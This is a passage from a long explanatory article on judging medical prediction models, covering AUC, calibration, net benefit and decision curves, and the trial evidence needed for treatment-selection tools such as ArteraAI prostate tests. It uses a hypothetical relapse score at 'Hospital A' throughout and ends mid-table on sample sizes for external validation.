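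The flags alone determine the order of only some of these pairs. In 57,600 of them, the score flagged the patient who relapsed and not the other, and in 12,600 it did the reverse. In the remaining 57,300, it flagged both patients or neither, so the order depends on their exact predicted risks. The AUC counts all the pairs equally, including pairs of patients whom no doctor would consider treating.

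The AUC depends only on the order of the estimated risks, so it can't show whether the estimates are right. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but no woman's estimated risk would reach 10%, the level at which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery.

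Some researchers object to the AUC when an event is rare, because a model can have a high AUC while most of its alarms are false. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of flagged patients who have the event with the share of events the model catches. Van Calster and colleagues reply that this measure leaves out the patients the model correctly does not flag, and that its value depends on how common the event is. The AUC does hide false alarms, but net benefit seems a better solution than the precision-recall curve because it counts those alarms and weighs the harm they do.

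### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The observed-to-expected ratio measures it for the group as a whole. The expected number of relapses is the sum of the predicted risks, so ten patients at 20% add two expected relapses. If the predicted risks at Hospital A add up to 120 and 150 patients relapse, the ratio is 150/120 = 1.25, and the model underestimates risk. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23 among the 894 women despite its AUC of 0.91.

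A model that gave every Hospital A patient a risk of 15% would have a ratio of exactly 1 but would be useless. The ratio should be close to 1 anyway on the data used to build a model, because fitting matches the model to those patients.

The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too extreme, which is the usual result of overfitting. It uses odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Statisticians fit this equation to the results:

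> log(odds of the event) = a + b × log(predicted odds)

The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a is 0. A patient with a predicted risk of 90% has predicted odds of 9. Halving the logarithm of the odds means taking their square root, so the real odds are 3 and the real risk is 75%. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has a real risk of 25%. The predictions are too extreme in both directions, and a doctor who trusted them would treat some patients too readily and reassure others too soon.

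A slope that low is realistic for a small study. In Riley and colleagues' simulation, regression models trained on 75 women had an average slope of 0.45, compared with 0.89 for those trained on 456. Gradient boosting had slopes of 0.18 and 0.22. Ridge regression, which shrinks the predictors' effects to prevent overfitting, overcorrected, with average slopes of 1.80 on 75 women and 1.10 on 456. Methods that prevent overfitting therefore still need enough patients.

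A calibration plot shows where the errors occur. The horizontal axis gives the predicted risk and the vertical axis the observed frequency, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. One way to draw the plot is to sort the patients into groups by predicted risk. For the relapse score, the groups might look like this:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average predicted risk | Patients who relapsed | Observed frequency |
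|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 450 | 5% | 27 | 6% |
| 10% to under 20% | 250 | 13% | 33 | 13% |
| 20% to under 40% | 240 | 26% | 60 | 25% |
| 40% or more | 60 | 55% | 30 | 50% |

The predicted risks add up to about 150, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1. The plot would show predictions that are slightly too extreme at both ends, as tends to happen with overfitting, but close agreement around 20%, where the hospital decides whom to treat. If the score had been badly wrong there, Hospital A would be treating the wrong number of people even with the same AUC.

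A calibration plot of grouped patients depends on how the analyst chooses the groups, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smooth curve fitted to the individual patients' data. They also advise against relying on a significance test for calibration, because such a test can easily miss a serious error in a small study and can flag a trivial one in a very large study.

### Net benefit

Ranking and calibration can both be good in a model that doesn't improve any decision. Net benefit measures whether acting on the model does more good than a simpler policy, such as treating everyone or no one:

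> net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (flagged patients who relapse), FP is the number of false positives (flagged patients who don't), n is the total number of patients, and t is the risk threshold for treatment.

The fraction t/(1 − t) is the ratio of harm to benefit that the threshold implies. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise relapse and H the harm of treating someone who wouldn't. For a patient whose risk is exactly t, treatment has an expected benefit of t × B and an expected harm of (1 − t) × H. If t is the right threshold, the two are equal, so H/B = t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 20%, this is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Hospital A's choice of 20% therefore implies that one needless treatment does a quarter as much harm as one needed treatment does good, so the hospital would accept up to four needless treatments for each needed one.

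The relapse score flags 90 of the 150 patients who relapse, a sensitivity of 60%. It does not flag 640 of the 850 patients who do not relapse, a specificity of 75%. Of the 300 patients it flags, 30% relapse. Its net benefit is 0.090 − 0.210 × 0.25 = 0.0375, compared with 0.150 − 0.850 × 0.25 = −0.0625 for treating everyone and 0 for treating no one.

The formula also fits the earlier comparison with doctors' unaided choices. Of the 300 patients doctors would choose, 75 would relapse without the drug and 225 would not.

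| Who gets the drug | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 150 | 850 | −0.0625 |
| 300 patients whom doctors choose unaided | 75 | 225 | 0.01875 |
| 300 patients whom the score flags | 90 | 210 | 0.0375 |

A value of 0.0375 means that using the score for 1,000 patients does as much good as giving the drug to 37.5 people who would otherwise relapse and to nobody who wouldn't. With the score, 90 people who would otherwise relapse get the drug, but 210 others are treated needlessly, which cancels the benefit to 52.5 of the 90. With a perfect model, all 150 people who would otherwise relapse would be treated, and nobody else. The score's gain over doctors' own choices is 18.75 per 1,000, half its gain over treating nobody.

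Compared with treating everyone, the score spares 640 of every 1,000 patients an unnecessary drug but misses 60 who would relapse. If missing one of those patients is as bad as treating four people needlessly, the 60 misses offset 240 of the 640 avoided treatments. The net gain is equivalent to avoiding 400 needless treatments per 1,000 patients.

The threshold has to be chosen on clinical grounds. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of searching the data for the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a decision curve, which plots net benefit over the whole range of reasonable thresholds beside the curves for treating everyone and no one. Whether it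 is better to treat everyone or no one depends on the threshold. At Hospital A, treating everyone does net harm at a threshold of 20%, so the score has to beat 0, the net benefit of treating no one. At 10%, treating everyone has a net benefit of about 0.056, so the score would have to beat that figure instead.

Results for ADNEX show why a model's net benefit should be compared with that of treating everyone. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 with benign ones, which gives a net benefit of 0.44. Because almost half the women had malignant tumours, giving every woman the extensive operation would have a net benefit of about 0.43. The model's advantage was equivalent to roughly 14 more correctly treated women per 1,000. Its AUC of 0.91 does not show how small this advantage is, though the advantage may well justify a model that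 costs little to use.

Van Calster and colleagues call net benefit a measure of clinical utility, but it isn't one in the strict sense, because it can be positive even if no patient did better. The formula counts every patient who would relapse and gets the drug as a full true positive, and it assumes the drug helps them all equally. If the add-on drug did nothing, the relapse score's net benefit would still be 0.0375.

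### Which measures to trust

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, using two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that a model with the correct probabilities will not, on average, score worse than a model with wrong ones. It should also either describe only statistical performance or correctly weigh the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and the F1 score met neither.

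Accuracy, the share of patients whom a model classifies correctly, is the measure most likely to mislead an ordinary reader. The relapse score correctly classifies 730 of the 1,000 patients (90 who relapsed and 640 who did not), an accuracy of 73%. A program that never flagged anyone would have an accuracy of 85% but find no relapses. The F1 score, popular in machine learning, combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the event. It does not count the patients the model was correct not to flag.

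They recommend that every study report four things:

- the AUC;
- a calibration plot;
- a measure such as net benefit, with a decision curve;
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients who had the event and those who didn't.

They consider calibration less important in internal than in external validation, because internal validation tests the model on patients from the same population it was developed on. They think the observed-to-expected ratio and the slope can be enough for an internal check. That seems right for the ratio, but the slope is worth requiring because it can expose an overfitted model before anyone spends money testing it elsewhere.

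### What a reader should look for

Two checklists help readers judge a development study. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report about a prediction model, whether they built it with regression or machine learning. A paper can report every item and still describe a bad study. PROBAST+AI is for judging the study itself, with 16 questions about how the developers built the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, each answered on a scale from "yes" to "no".

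| Problem | What the paper should report (TRIPOD+AI) | What the reader should check (PROBAST+AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Too few events | How the researchers chose the sample size, and the number of events in each analysis | Was the sample reasonably large? |
| Overfitting | Every step of model building, including the tuning of settings, and the method of internal validation | Did they do more than test on the development data, and did they repeat every step when resampling? |
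| Leakage | How and when staff measured each predictor, and how the researchers divided the data | Would each predictor be available when doctors use the model, and did the test data stay separate? |
| Altered event rate | Any method used to balance common and rare outcomes | Did the evaluation use data with the natural event rate? |
| Selective measures | All performance measures, with confidence intervals and results for key groups of patients | Did they assess discrimination, calibration and net benefit? |

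Moons and colleagues usefully separate the quality of a model from the risk of bias in its reported performance. Depending on how carefully a model was evaluated, its figures can be trustworthy even if it was badly built, or untrustworthy even if it is good. A "no" to one of their assessment questions doesn't automatically put a study at high risk of bias. They also allow a study without external validation to be rated at low risk of bias if the dataset was large and the internal validation sound.

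The guidance papers share authors, so readers shouldn't count each one as separate confirmation. Gary Collins, a medical statistician, is an author of both checklists, the guidance on performance measures, the advice on internal validation and the sample-size simulation. Ben Van Calster is an author of all of these except the simulation. Support for the general approach is still broad, because large panels voted on the checklists. The second survey for TRIPOD+AI had 200 respondents, and the last one for PROBAST+AI had 131.

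Researchers report an AUC much more often than they follow the advice on calibration. In the 2023 review of 119 studies, 97% reported discrimination. According to Saram Consulting's *Two of Eighty-Six* (2026), a 2025 review in *npj Digital Medicine* found that only three or four of 86 AI models for digital markers of Alzheimer's disease had a calibration check (the review gives both numbers). Only one of the 86 studies acknowledged the TRIPOD guidelines. The 21 Alzheimer's models with reported performance had an average AUC of 0.887.

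Poor reporting can make a model's accuracy hard to judge. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies it covered did not report calibration, tuning, decision thresholds or safeguards against leakage. Under the new version, the ratings would mostly have reflected missing information instead of known faults. When a paper omits calibration, the model's predicted risks may still be accurate, but a hospital planning to treat everyone with a risk above 20% has no evidence that 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk will have the predicted outcome.

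## Testing whether the model picks the right treatment

A well-calibrated relapse score gives Hospital A a good estimate of how many patients will relapse without the add-on drug. But the decision to prescribe depends on how much the drug lowers each patient's risk. The score cannot estimate this because no patient in the training records took the drug.

### One score, three possible drugs

The relapse rate is 30% in flagged patients and 8.6% in the others. These rates are compatible with a drug that works equally well in everyone, only in patients with low scores, or only in patients with high scores.

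| How the drug works | Relapse in flagged patients, without and with it | Relapse in the others, without and with it | Relapses prevented by treating the 300 flagged | Relapses prevented by treating the other 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts relapse by a fifth in everyone | 30% → 24% | 8.6% → 6.9% | 18 | 12 |
| Works only in low scorers | 30% → 30% | 8.6% → 4.3% | 0 | 30 |
| Works only in high scorers | 30% → 15% | 8.6% → 8.6% | 45 | 0 |

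If the drug cuts everyone's risk of relapse by a fifth, Hospital A's plan is sensible. The hospital would need to treat about 17 flagged patients to prevent one relapse, compared with 58 of the others. The earlier comparison of policies also assumed the same proportional benefit for everyone, but from a drug that prevented a third of relapses.

If the drug works only in low scorers, the same plan is the worst possible one. This could happen if patients with several earlier relapses have a disease that no longer responds to drugs of this type. The 300 flagged patients would take the drug without benefit, and the 700 who could have benefited would not get it.

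Suppose another hospital already gives the drug to everyone and looks up how its patients did. Depending on the drug, the relapse rates for low and high scorers are 6.9% and 24%, 4.3% and 30%, or 8.6% and 15%. Low scorers relapse less often than high scorers in all three cases, including the one where the drug does nothing for low scorers. An analyst with only these data might call the low scorers "responders" and recommend the drug for them, but the data show only that their disease is milder. To learn who benefits, the analyst also needs data on comparable patients who did not take the drug.

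### Why nobody can observe one patient's benefit

A patient who takes a drug and stays well might have stayed well without it. Statisticians describe this with two potential outcomes for each patient, one with the treatment and one without. The patient's treatment effect is the difference between these outcomes, which nobody can measure because only one of them happens.

Researchers can estimate the individualised treatment effect, which is an average over patients who share the same recorded characteristics x:

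> effect at x = P(relapse with the drug, given x) − P(relapse without the drug, given x)

A negative value means that the drug helps. For flagged patients, a drug that cuts relapse by a fifth has an effect of 24% − 30% = −6 percentage points. This could mean that, out of 100 flagged patients, the drug prevented relapse in six and harmed none, or that it prevented relapse in ten and caused it in four others who would have stayed well. Both would produce the same counts in any trial, so calling the effect "individualised" slightly overstates what the method can show.

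A treatment-selection model is harder to check than a prognostic one. Hospital A tests the relapse score by comparing each prediction with what happened to the patient, but no patient's record shows how much a treatment helped. Researchers therefore have to group patients with similar predicted effects and compare treated and untreated patients within each group.

That comparison can be badly misleading in ordinary records, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose that the drug cuts every patient's risk of relapse by a fifth, and that doctors give it to the half of the high scorers who look frailest. Without the drug, 40% of the frail half and 20% of the other half would relapse. The drug lowers the frail half's rate to 32%, so the records show relapses in 32% of treated high scorers and 20% of untreated ones. If doctors treated low scorers more or less at random, the records for that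 group would correctly show a benefit, with relapse rates of 6.9% on the drug and 8.6% off it. The analyst would correctly conclude that the drug helps low scorers but wrongly conclude that it harms high scorers.

Statistical adjustment can correct this error if the records contain whatever made those patients look frail. They often don't, because a doctor may have noticed it without recording it.

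### The trial that can answer the question

Random assignment removes the doctors' choice. Hospital A could test the claim that flagged patients gain more from the drug in five steps:

1. Write down the score, the 20% cut-off, the outcome and the analysis before anyone sees results.
2. Calculate every patient's score before treatment starts.
3. Assign patients at random to the drug or to standard treatment, including those the score doesn't flag.
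4. Compare relapses with and without the drug, separately for flagged and unflagged patients.
5. Test whether the two effects differ by more than chance would explain.

The fifth step is to test for a treatment-by-marker interaction. Suppose a trial has 2,000 patients, 600 of them flagged as high scorers, and half of each group gets the drug. If the drug works only in high scorers, about 90 of the 300 flagged patients without it relapse, compared with 45 of the 300 with it, a difference of 15 percentage points. Among the other 1,400 patients, about 60 relapse in each arm. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 15 − 0 = 15 points. In a trial of this size, chance typically changes that estimate by less than 4 points, so the result would be clear.

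A drug that cuts relapse by a fifth in everyone is much harder to characterise. It lowers the risk by 6 points in one group and 1.7 in the other, and the 4.3-point difference is hardly larger than the typical chance error. There is no interaction on the relative scale, because the drug prevents the same fraction of relapses in both groups. A trial report should therefore include the absolute effect in each group as well as a P value, since a patient weighing side effects needs to know whether the drug lowers the risk by 6 points or 1.7.

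Checking whether a treatment has a significant effect in one group but not in another is a common but unreliable way to test whether a model picks the right treatment. In *A Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model to Guide Use of Whole-Pelvic Radiation Therapy*, Sayan, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the prognostic ArteraAI score to 81 men from a trial that compared radiotherapy to the whole pelvis with radiotherapy to the prostate only. Among high-risk men, the wider treatment lowered the five-year rate of recurrence on blood tests from 79% to 41%, with a confidence interval that excluded no effect. Among the rest, it lowered the rate from 33% to 18%, with an interval that included no effect. Judged by significance alone, only high-risk men should get the wider treatment. But the interaction had a P value of 0.30, so chance could easily explain the difference between the groups, and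 Sayan and colleagues treat the finding only as a hypothesis. They estimate that a proper test would need about 500 men, assuming the interaction is real and about as large as they observed.

Fixing the analysis in advance matters because there are many ways to divide patients. A team that tests 20 independent markers, none of which predicts treatment benefit, has a 64% chance of finding at least one with an interaction P value under 0.05.

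### When an old trial can stand in for a new one

A new trial may take a decade in a slow disease such as early prostate cancer. If an earlier trial randomised patients to the same treatment and kept their samples, researchers can apply a new marker to those samples and reanalyse the trial. Random assignment still protects the comparison, because neither doctors nor patients knew the marker results when the trial began.

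Simon, Paik and Hayes set conditions for testing a biomarker on stored samples from a completed trial in *Use of archived specimens in evaluation of prognostic and predictive biomarkers* (2009). Enough of the trial's patients must have usable samples, and those patients should resemble the rest. The test must work reliably on stored samples. Researchers must fully define a single test and write a full analysis plan before they run it, and a second trial should confirm the result.

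These conditions prevent the usual abuse, in which a team adjusts its marker on the trial data and then reports the same data as a validation. An old trial can still be out of date, because the effect it measured may have changed if doctors now give stronger radiotherapy or find spread earlier on better scans. A new drug has no finished trial to reanalyze, which is one practical reason to require a prospective trial for it, as Aldea and colleagues do for class C2.

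The relapse score has an advantage here because it needs no tissue. If the add-on drug's maker ran a randomised trial and recorded age, earlier relapses, current drugs and blood results at the start, Hospital A could calculate every participant's score without recruiting new patients, provided the maker shared the data.

### Selecting by risk and modelling the effect

Kent, Paulus and colleagues, in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (2020), distinguish two ways to use trial data for individual treatment decisions. In risk modelling, researchers group trial patients by their predicted risk of the outcome without treatment and compare the trial arms at each level of risk. In effect modelling, they fit a model with terms for the treatment and its interactions with patients' characteristics to predict the benefit directly.

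Risk modelling relies on the fact that patients at higher risk often benefit more from treatment. When a drug removes the same fraction of events in everyone, ranking patients by risk also ranks them by absolute benefit, so a good prognostic score is all a doctor needs. The trial analysis checks whether that fraction is constant. It would flag all three imagined drugs, because their effects vary with the relapse score, but it would miss a drug whose effect depends on something unrelated to risk, such as a mutation equally common in mild and severe disease.

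Effect modelling can find that kind of pattern, but it needs far more data and overfits more easily. The relapse score is one number, so testing it takes one interaction, whereas a model with 16 characteristics has 16 possible interactions before counting combinations. Each interaction is the difference between two effects that are themselves differences between noisy rates. The PATH Statement therefore gives more cautious guidance on effect modelling.

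Hospital A can therefore use its score to select patients without building an effect model, if trial data show how the drug's effect changes with the score. Many companies and researchers hope to go further and use machine learning to discover which patients benefit, based on a long list of their characteristics.

### Seventeen methods on two stroke trials

In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) tested that hope on unusually good data. The International Stroke Trial (IST) randomly assigned 19,435 patients at 467 hospitals to aspirin or no aspirin soon after a suspected stroke. The Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (CAST) assigned 21,106 patients at 413 hospitals to aspirin or a placebo, and 20,614 remained after data cleaning. Aspirin helped modestly in both trials, leaving about 13 fewer patients per 1,000 dead or dependent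 on others at the end of follow-up.

They tried 17 methods that medical researchers use to estimate individualised effects. The simplest type, the T-learner, fits one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then subtracts the two predicted risks. An S-learner fits a single model with treatment as an input and runs it twice for each patient, with treatment switched on and off. An X-learner uses each arm's model to fill in the other arm's missing outcomes, then models the differences. A causal forest grows many decision trees that split patients where the treatment's effect seems to differ. The other methods included two based on neural networks.

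The inputs were 16 facts recorded at the start, such as age, sex, blood pressure, level of consciousness and brain scan results, plus three more for IST. Chen and colleagues trained each method on two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the remaining third. They also repeated the random split up to 1,000 times, trained on European patients and tested on the rest, pooled the two trials, and trained on each trial and tested on the other.

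One of their main measures was the c-for-benefit, which adapts the AUC to treatment effects. Researchers pair each treated patient with an untreated patient for whom the model predicts the same effect. If only the untreated patient had the bad outcome, the pair counts as a benefit. If only the treated patient had it, the pair counts as harm, and if both had the same outcome, the pair counts as no effect. The c-for-benefit is the probability that, out of two pairs with different observed results, the model predicted more benefit for the pair that showed more. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Even a perfect model would score well below 1, because much of the difference between any two patients' outcomes depends on luck.

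A second measure, the calibration-based pseudo R-squared, sorts patients into groups by predicted effect and compares the prediction with the observed difference between the arms. A value near 1 is good, and a negative value means that doctors would have done better to assume the average effect for everybody. These are results for death or dependency at six months in IST:

| Method | c-for-benefit, training | c-for-benefit, test | Pseudo R-squared, training | Pseudo R-squared, test |
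|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner with a random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.245 | −5.855 |
| T-learner with logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.685 | −1.701 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.083 | 0.053 |
| X-learner with Bayesian trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.430 | 0.426 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.062 | −0.014 |

On the test patients, all 17 methods had a c-for-benefit between 0.491 and 0.524. Of the 16 methods with a pseudo R-squared, 14 had a negative one in the test data. The random forest's 0.972 reflects extreme overfitting. Deep trees nearly memorise the outcomes in their own arm. For a patient who took aspirin and died, the aspirin model therefore gives a high risk and the no-aspirin model gives an ordinary one, so the difference looks like harm from aspirin. This memorisation doesn't help with new patients, whose outcomes were not in the training data.

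The X-learner with Bayesian trees did hold up on the second measure, but it was the best of many methods, and its c-for-benefit was barely above chance. Training on one trial and testing on the other produced the same disappointing pattern, whichever trial was used for training.

Checks that researchers often rely on would have missed this failure. The predicted effects from most of the models covered a similar range in the training and test patients, which looks reassuring. Simple methods also predicted outcomes accurately, so good outcome prediction is poor evidence that a model can identify who benefits.

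Chen and colleagues also ran simulations modelled on the two trials, in which they knew each patient's true effect because they had written the formula for it. When the form of the model matched the formula, several logistic regression methods and one based on support vector machines recovered the effects accurately, but the causal forest and the T-learner with a random forest did poorly even then. When the characteristics in the model barely influenced the treatment's effect, the methods did not estimate the effects correctly.

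The last simulation suggests an objection to the main result, that aspirin may help nearly everyone by about the same small amount. If so, there was no meaningful variation in benefit to find, and a c-for-benefit of 0.5 is the correct result. Chen and colleagues reply that aspirin seems to inhibit clotting less well in postmenopausal women than in men who have had a stroke. They call this evidence suggestive, but it gives little indication of how much the benefit varied, if at all, in these trials.

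The size of the trials adds to the doubt, because even the IST, with nearly 20,000 patients, could have missed real but modest variation in aspirin's benefit. A quarter of its test patients is about 1,500 people. If half of them have a bad outcome, chance typically moves the difference between the arms by about 2.6 percentage points, twice aspirin's average benefit.

So the study is weak evidence that the methods can't find real differences in benefit, but much stronger evidence that they will report differences whether or not any exist. Every method predicted that aspirin would harm some patients, and a hospital that withheld it from them would probably have left people dead or disabled who could have recovered. The remedy is to test predicted effects, as the study did, on randomised patients whom the developers kept out of training.

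### The ArteraAI test for hormone therapy

One AI tool, for prostate cancer, has passed a test of that kind. Hormone therapy suppresses testosterone, which many prostate cancers need to grow, and adding it to radiotherapy lowers the risk of distant spread. But it also causes hot flushes, loss of libido, muscle loss and weaker bones, and most men with cancer confined to the prostate never develop distant spread after radiotherapy alone.

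Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, built a model to identify the men who benefit from about four months of hormone therapy. They first trained a neural network to recognise tissue features in 2.5 million image patches from four trials, without any outcome data. They then used the images, clinical data and outcomes of 2,024 men from two of the trials to predict the effect of hormone therapy. Every man in one of these two trials had hormone therapy and nobody in the other did, so the predicted effect could also reflect other differences between the trials.

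The validation avoided this weakness by using a fifth trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Before looking at its outcomes, Spratt and colleagues fixed the model and a cut-off that marked the top third of the development patients as likely to benefit. Two statisticians then ran the analysis. Spratt and colleagues call them independent, but both are affiliated with Artera, the test's maker.

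Slides were available for 1,594 of the trial's 1,974 men, and half of the men had at least 14.9 years of follow-up.

| Men in RTOG 9408 | Distant spread within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | Distant spread within 15 years, with hormone therapy | Reduction in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 3.9 |
| 543 marked as likely to benefit | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 (5.4 to 15.5) |
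| 1,051 others | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 (−2.8 to 3.7) |

In the preprint, Spratt and colleagues reported a P value of 0.01 for the interaction. The results also show that data from treated patients alone can be misleading. Among men who had hormone therapy, those marked as likely to benefit had less distant spread than the others (4.0% against 6.9%). Among men who had radiotherapy alone, those marked as likely to benefit had about twice as much distant spread as the others.

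Spratt and colleagues conclude that hormone therapy did not benefit the other 1,051 men, but the confidence interval includes reductions of up to 3.7 points, almost as large as the average benefit in the whole trial. The best estimate is still close to zero, and a man who dreads the side effects could reasonably decline the therapy. His doctor shouldn't tell him, though, that it is certain not to help.

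The interaction is also not statistically significant when the outcome is death from any cause (P = 0.23), or distant spread or death from any cause (P = 0.31). Spratt and colleagues explain that 78% of the deaths in the trial were not from prostate cancer, so those outcomes mostly measure the men's other illnesses. That is a good reason for developers to train on distant spread, but the trial doesn't show that choosing hormone therapy by the test helps men live longer.

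### Later tests of the prostate model

Artera and its academic partners have since applied related models to other treatment decisions. *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate model trained to choose between 4 and 28 months of hormone therapy for men with high-risk cancer. It was validated on 1,192 men from a trial that had randomised that choice. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy* (Parker, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports using the existing prognostic score to select men for abiraterone, a stronger hormone drug, in data on 1,137 men from two trials.

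| Study | Treatment added | Men marked as likely to gain more | The others | Interaction P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 24 more months of hormone therapy | 785 men; distant spread at 15 years fell by 14 points | 407 men; no change | 0.04 |
| Parker and colleagues | Abiraterone | 268 men; alive without distant spread at 5 years rose from 62% to 81% | 869 men; rose from 82% to 84% | 0.02 |

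Both results agree in direction with the RTOG 9408 validation, but neither replicates it, because they test different treatments and, in Armstrong's case, a different model. Armstrong and colleagues write that about a third of men with high-risk cancer could "safely" avoid the extra 24 months. Their confidence interval for those men runs from a 39% reduction in the rate of distant spread to an 84% increase, which is too wide to show that avoiding the extra treatment is safe.

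Parker's study is an example of selecting patients for treatment by baseline risk. Abiraterone lowered the rate of spread or death by 53% in the very-high-risk men and by 17% in the others, so the relative effect, as well as the absolute one, seems to have grown with risk. The cut-off for very high risk is somewhat suspect. Parker and colleagues describe it as previously established, but a 2025 account of the conference presentation, UroToday's *Multimodal artificial intelligence (MMAI) model to identify benefit*, called the same division (the top quarter of scores against the rest) "data-driven". If the researchers originally chose it by looking at these trials, the difference in relative effect between the groups is partly a product of that choice.

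A sample test report from Artera nevertheless uses the cut-off to classify 75% of men as "not likely" to benefit from abiraterone. The data support only the weaker claim that these men benefited less on average. The confidence interval for this group includes a reduction of more than a third in the rate of cancer spread or death.

In the Australian trial of the short-term test, men's choices about hormone therapy followed its absolute rather than relative benefit, as risk modelling would recommend. Wegener and colleagues report that 17 of the 30 men whom the test marked as likely to gain from the therapy declined it. Those 17 had a median ten-year risk of distant spread of 2.5%. If hormone therapy removed about two-thirds of that risk, as it did for marked men in RTOG 9408, it would prevent distant spread in fewer than two men in 100. Among marked men with a risk under 3%, 12 of 13 declined,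 and among those between 3% and 10%, 12 of 17 accepted.

### What nobody has yet shown about it

RTOG 9408 meets most of the conditions that Simon, Paik and Hayes set for archived samples. Slides survived for 81% of the men, and Spratt and colleagues fixed the model before the analysis. The unmet condition is a second randomised trial that confirms the short-term test for the same decision.

That confirmation is more urgent because most men in the model's source trials received lower radiation doses than men do now. Wegener and colleagues point out that hormone therapy may add less at higher doses, in which case the test could identify the right men but overestimate how much they benefit. Their trial will follow 800 men on current doses, but all of them will receive the test and none will be randomised to hormone therapy.

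The Cancer Letter's *Decipher prostate test predicts benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiation* (2026) covers a competing test, which measures gene activity in the tumour. In a retrospective analysis of RTOG 0815, a more recent randomised trial, Decipher predicted who benefits from short-term hormone therapy with higher-dose radiotherapy. The Artera test needs to be checked on the same kind of data. ASTRO's *First-of-its-kind genomic test predicts benefit from hormone therapy added to radiation* describes BALANCE, a trial designed from the start to validate a gene test in men whose cancer had returned after surgery. Men with one tumour subtype had far fewer recurrences when they took the hormone drug apalutamide, but men without that subtype did not benefit from it.

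It is also unclear whether the short-term test selects treatment equally well for African American men. The validation group included 306 of them (19%), which Spratt and colleagues say is too few to tell. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls AI pathology tests of this kind promising but "not yet fully deployment-ready", partly because old trial slides may not represent how ordinary laboratories prepare and scan tissue.

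Prospective data on the Artera tests are only beginning to arrive. The company's DIRECT-AI registry enrolled its first patient in August 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026). A registry can record how doctors use a test and how their patients fare, but it doesn't assign treatment at random. If doctors follow the test, nearly all the men it marks will have hormone therapy and nearly all the others won't, leaving few untreated men in the first group and few treated men in the second for comparison.

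## Testing the model at other healthcare providers

Hospital A has tested the relapse score only on its own patients, so nobody knows whether it would work at Hospital B. External validation means testing an unchanged model on patients from another place, period or kind of care. Existing records with enough follow-up are sufficient to validate a prognostic model. Validating a treatment-selection model also requires comparable treated and untreated patients at the new place, which usually means running a second randomised trial.

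### Designing the test

Hospital A first has to freeze the score, meaning the model and everything used with it, including the units of each blood test, the rule for filling in missing values and the 20% cut-off. If Hospital B refits the model or moves the cut-off to suit its own records, it is no longer testing Hospital A's score. Hospital B may well want to adjust the score later, but it needs to test the unchanged version first.

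The test sites should match the intended use. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, distinguish between models meant for the hospital that built them and models meant for use elsewhere. If a university hospital builds a model only for its own use, other hospitals' patients serve as a stress test, and a poor result on patients unlike its own may not matter much. If it wants to offer the model to small community hospitals, it should test the model there, because a good result at another university hospital is a weak substitute.

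The sites also have to record the model's inputs. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (de Winkel, Maas and colleagues, 2024) tested a six-predictor model of recovery after a burst brain aneurysm in 14 separate studies. The two studies with the lowest AUCs had no data on the aneurysm's size or location, so the researchers had to estimate these two predictors from the rest of the data. A poor result at such a site may be due to the missing data as much as to the model.

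The outcome needs the same definition and length of follow-up at every provider. If Hospital A counts a relapse whenever a doctor records one, but Hospital B counts one only when the patient is readmitted, the score will appear to overestimate risk at Hospital B. Researchers sometimes have to convert between measures. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) combined depression scores from three questionnaires by expressing each score as a percentage of the questionnaire's maximum.

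The number of events determines how large the test must be. Suppose the score is perfectly calibrated and 15% of patients relapse. The observed-to-expected ratio should then be 1, but chance will move it. The standard error of its logarithm is about √((1 − 0.15)/number of relapses), which gives these ranges:

| Relapses in the test | Patients needed | Range in which the ratio will fall 95% of the time |
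|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 0.72 to 1.39 |
| 100 | 667 | 0.83 to 1.20 |
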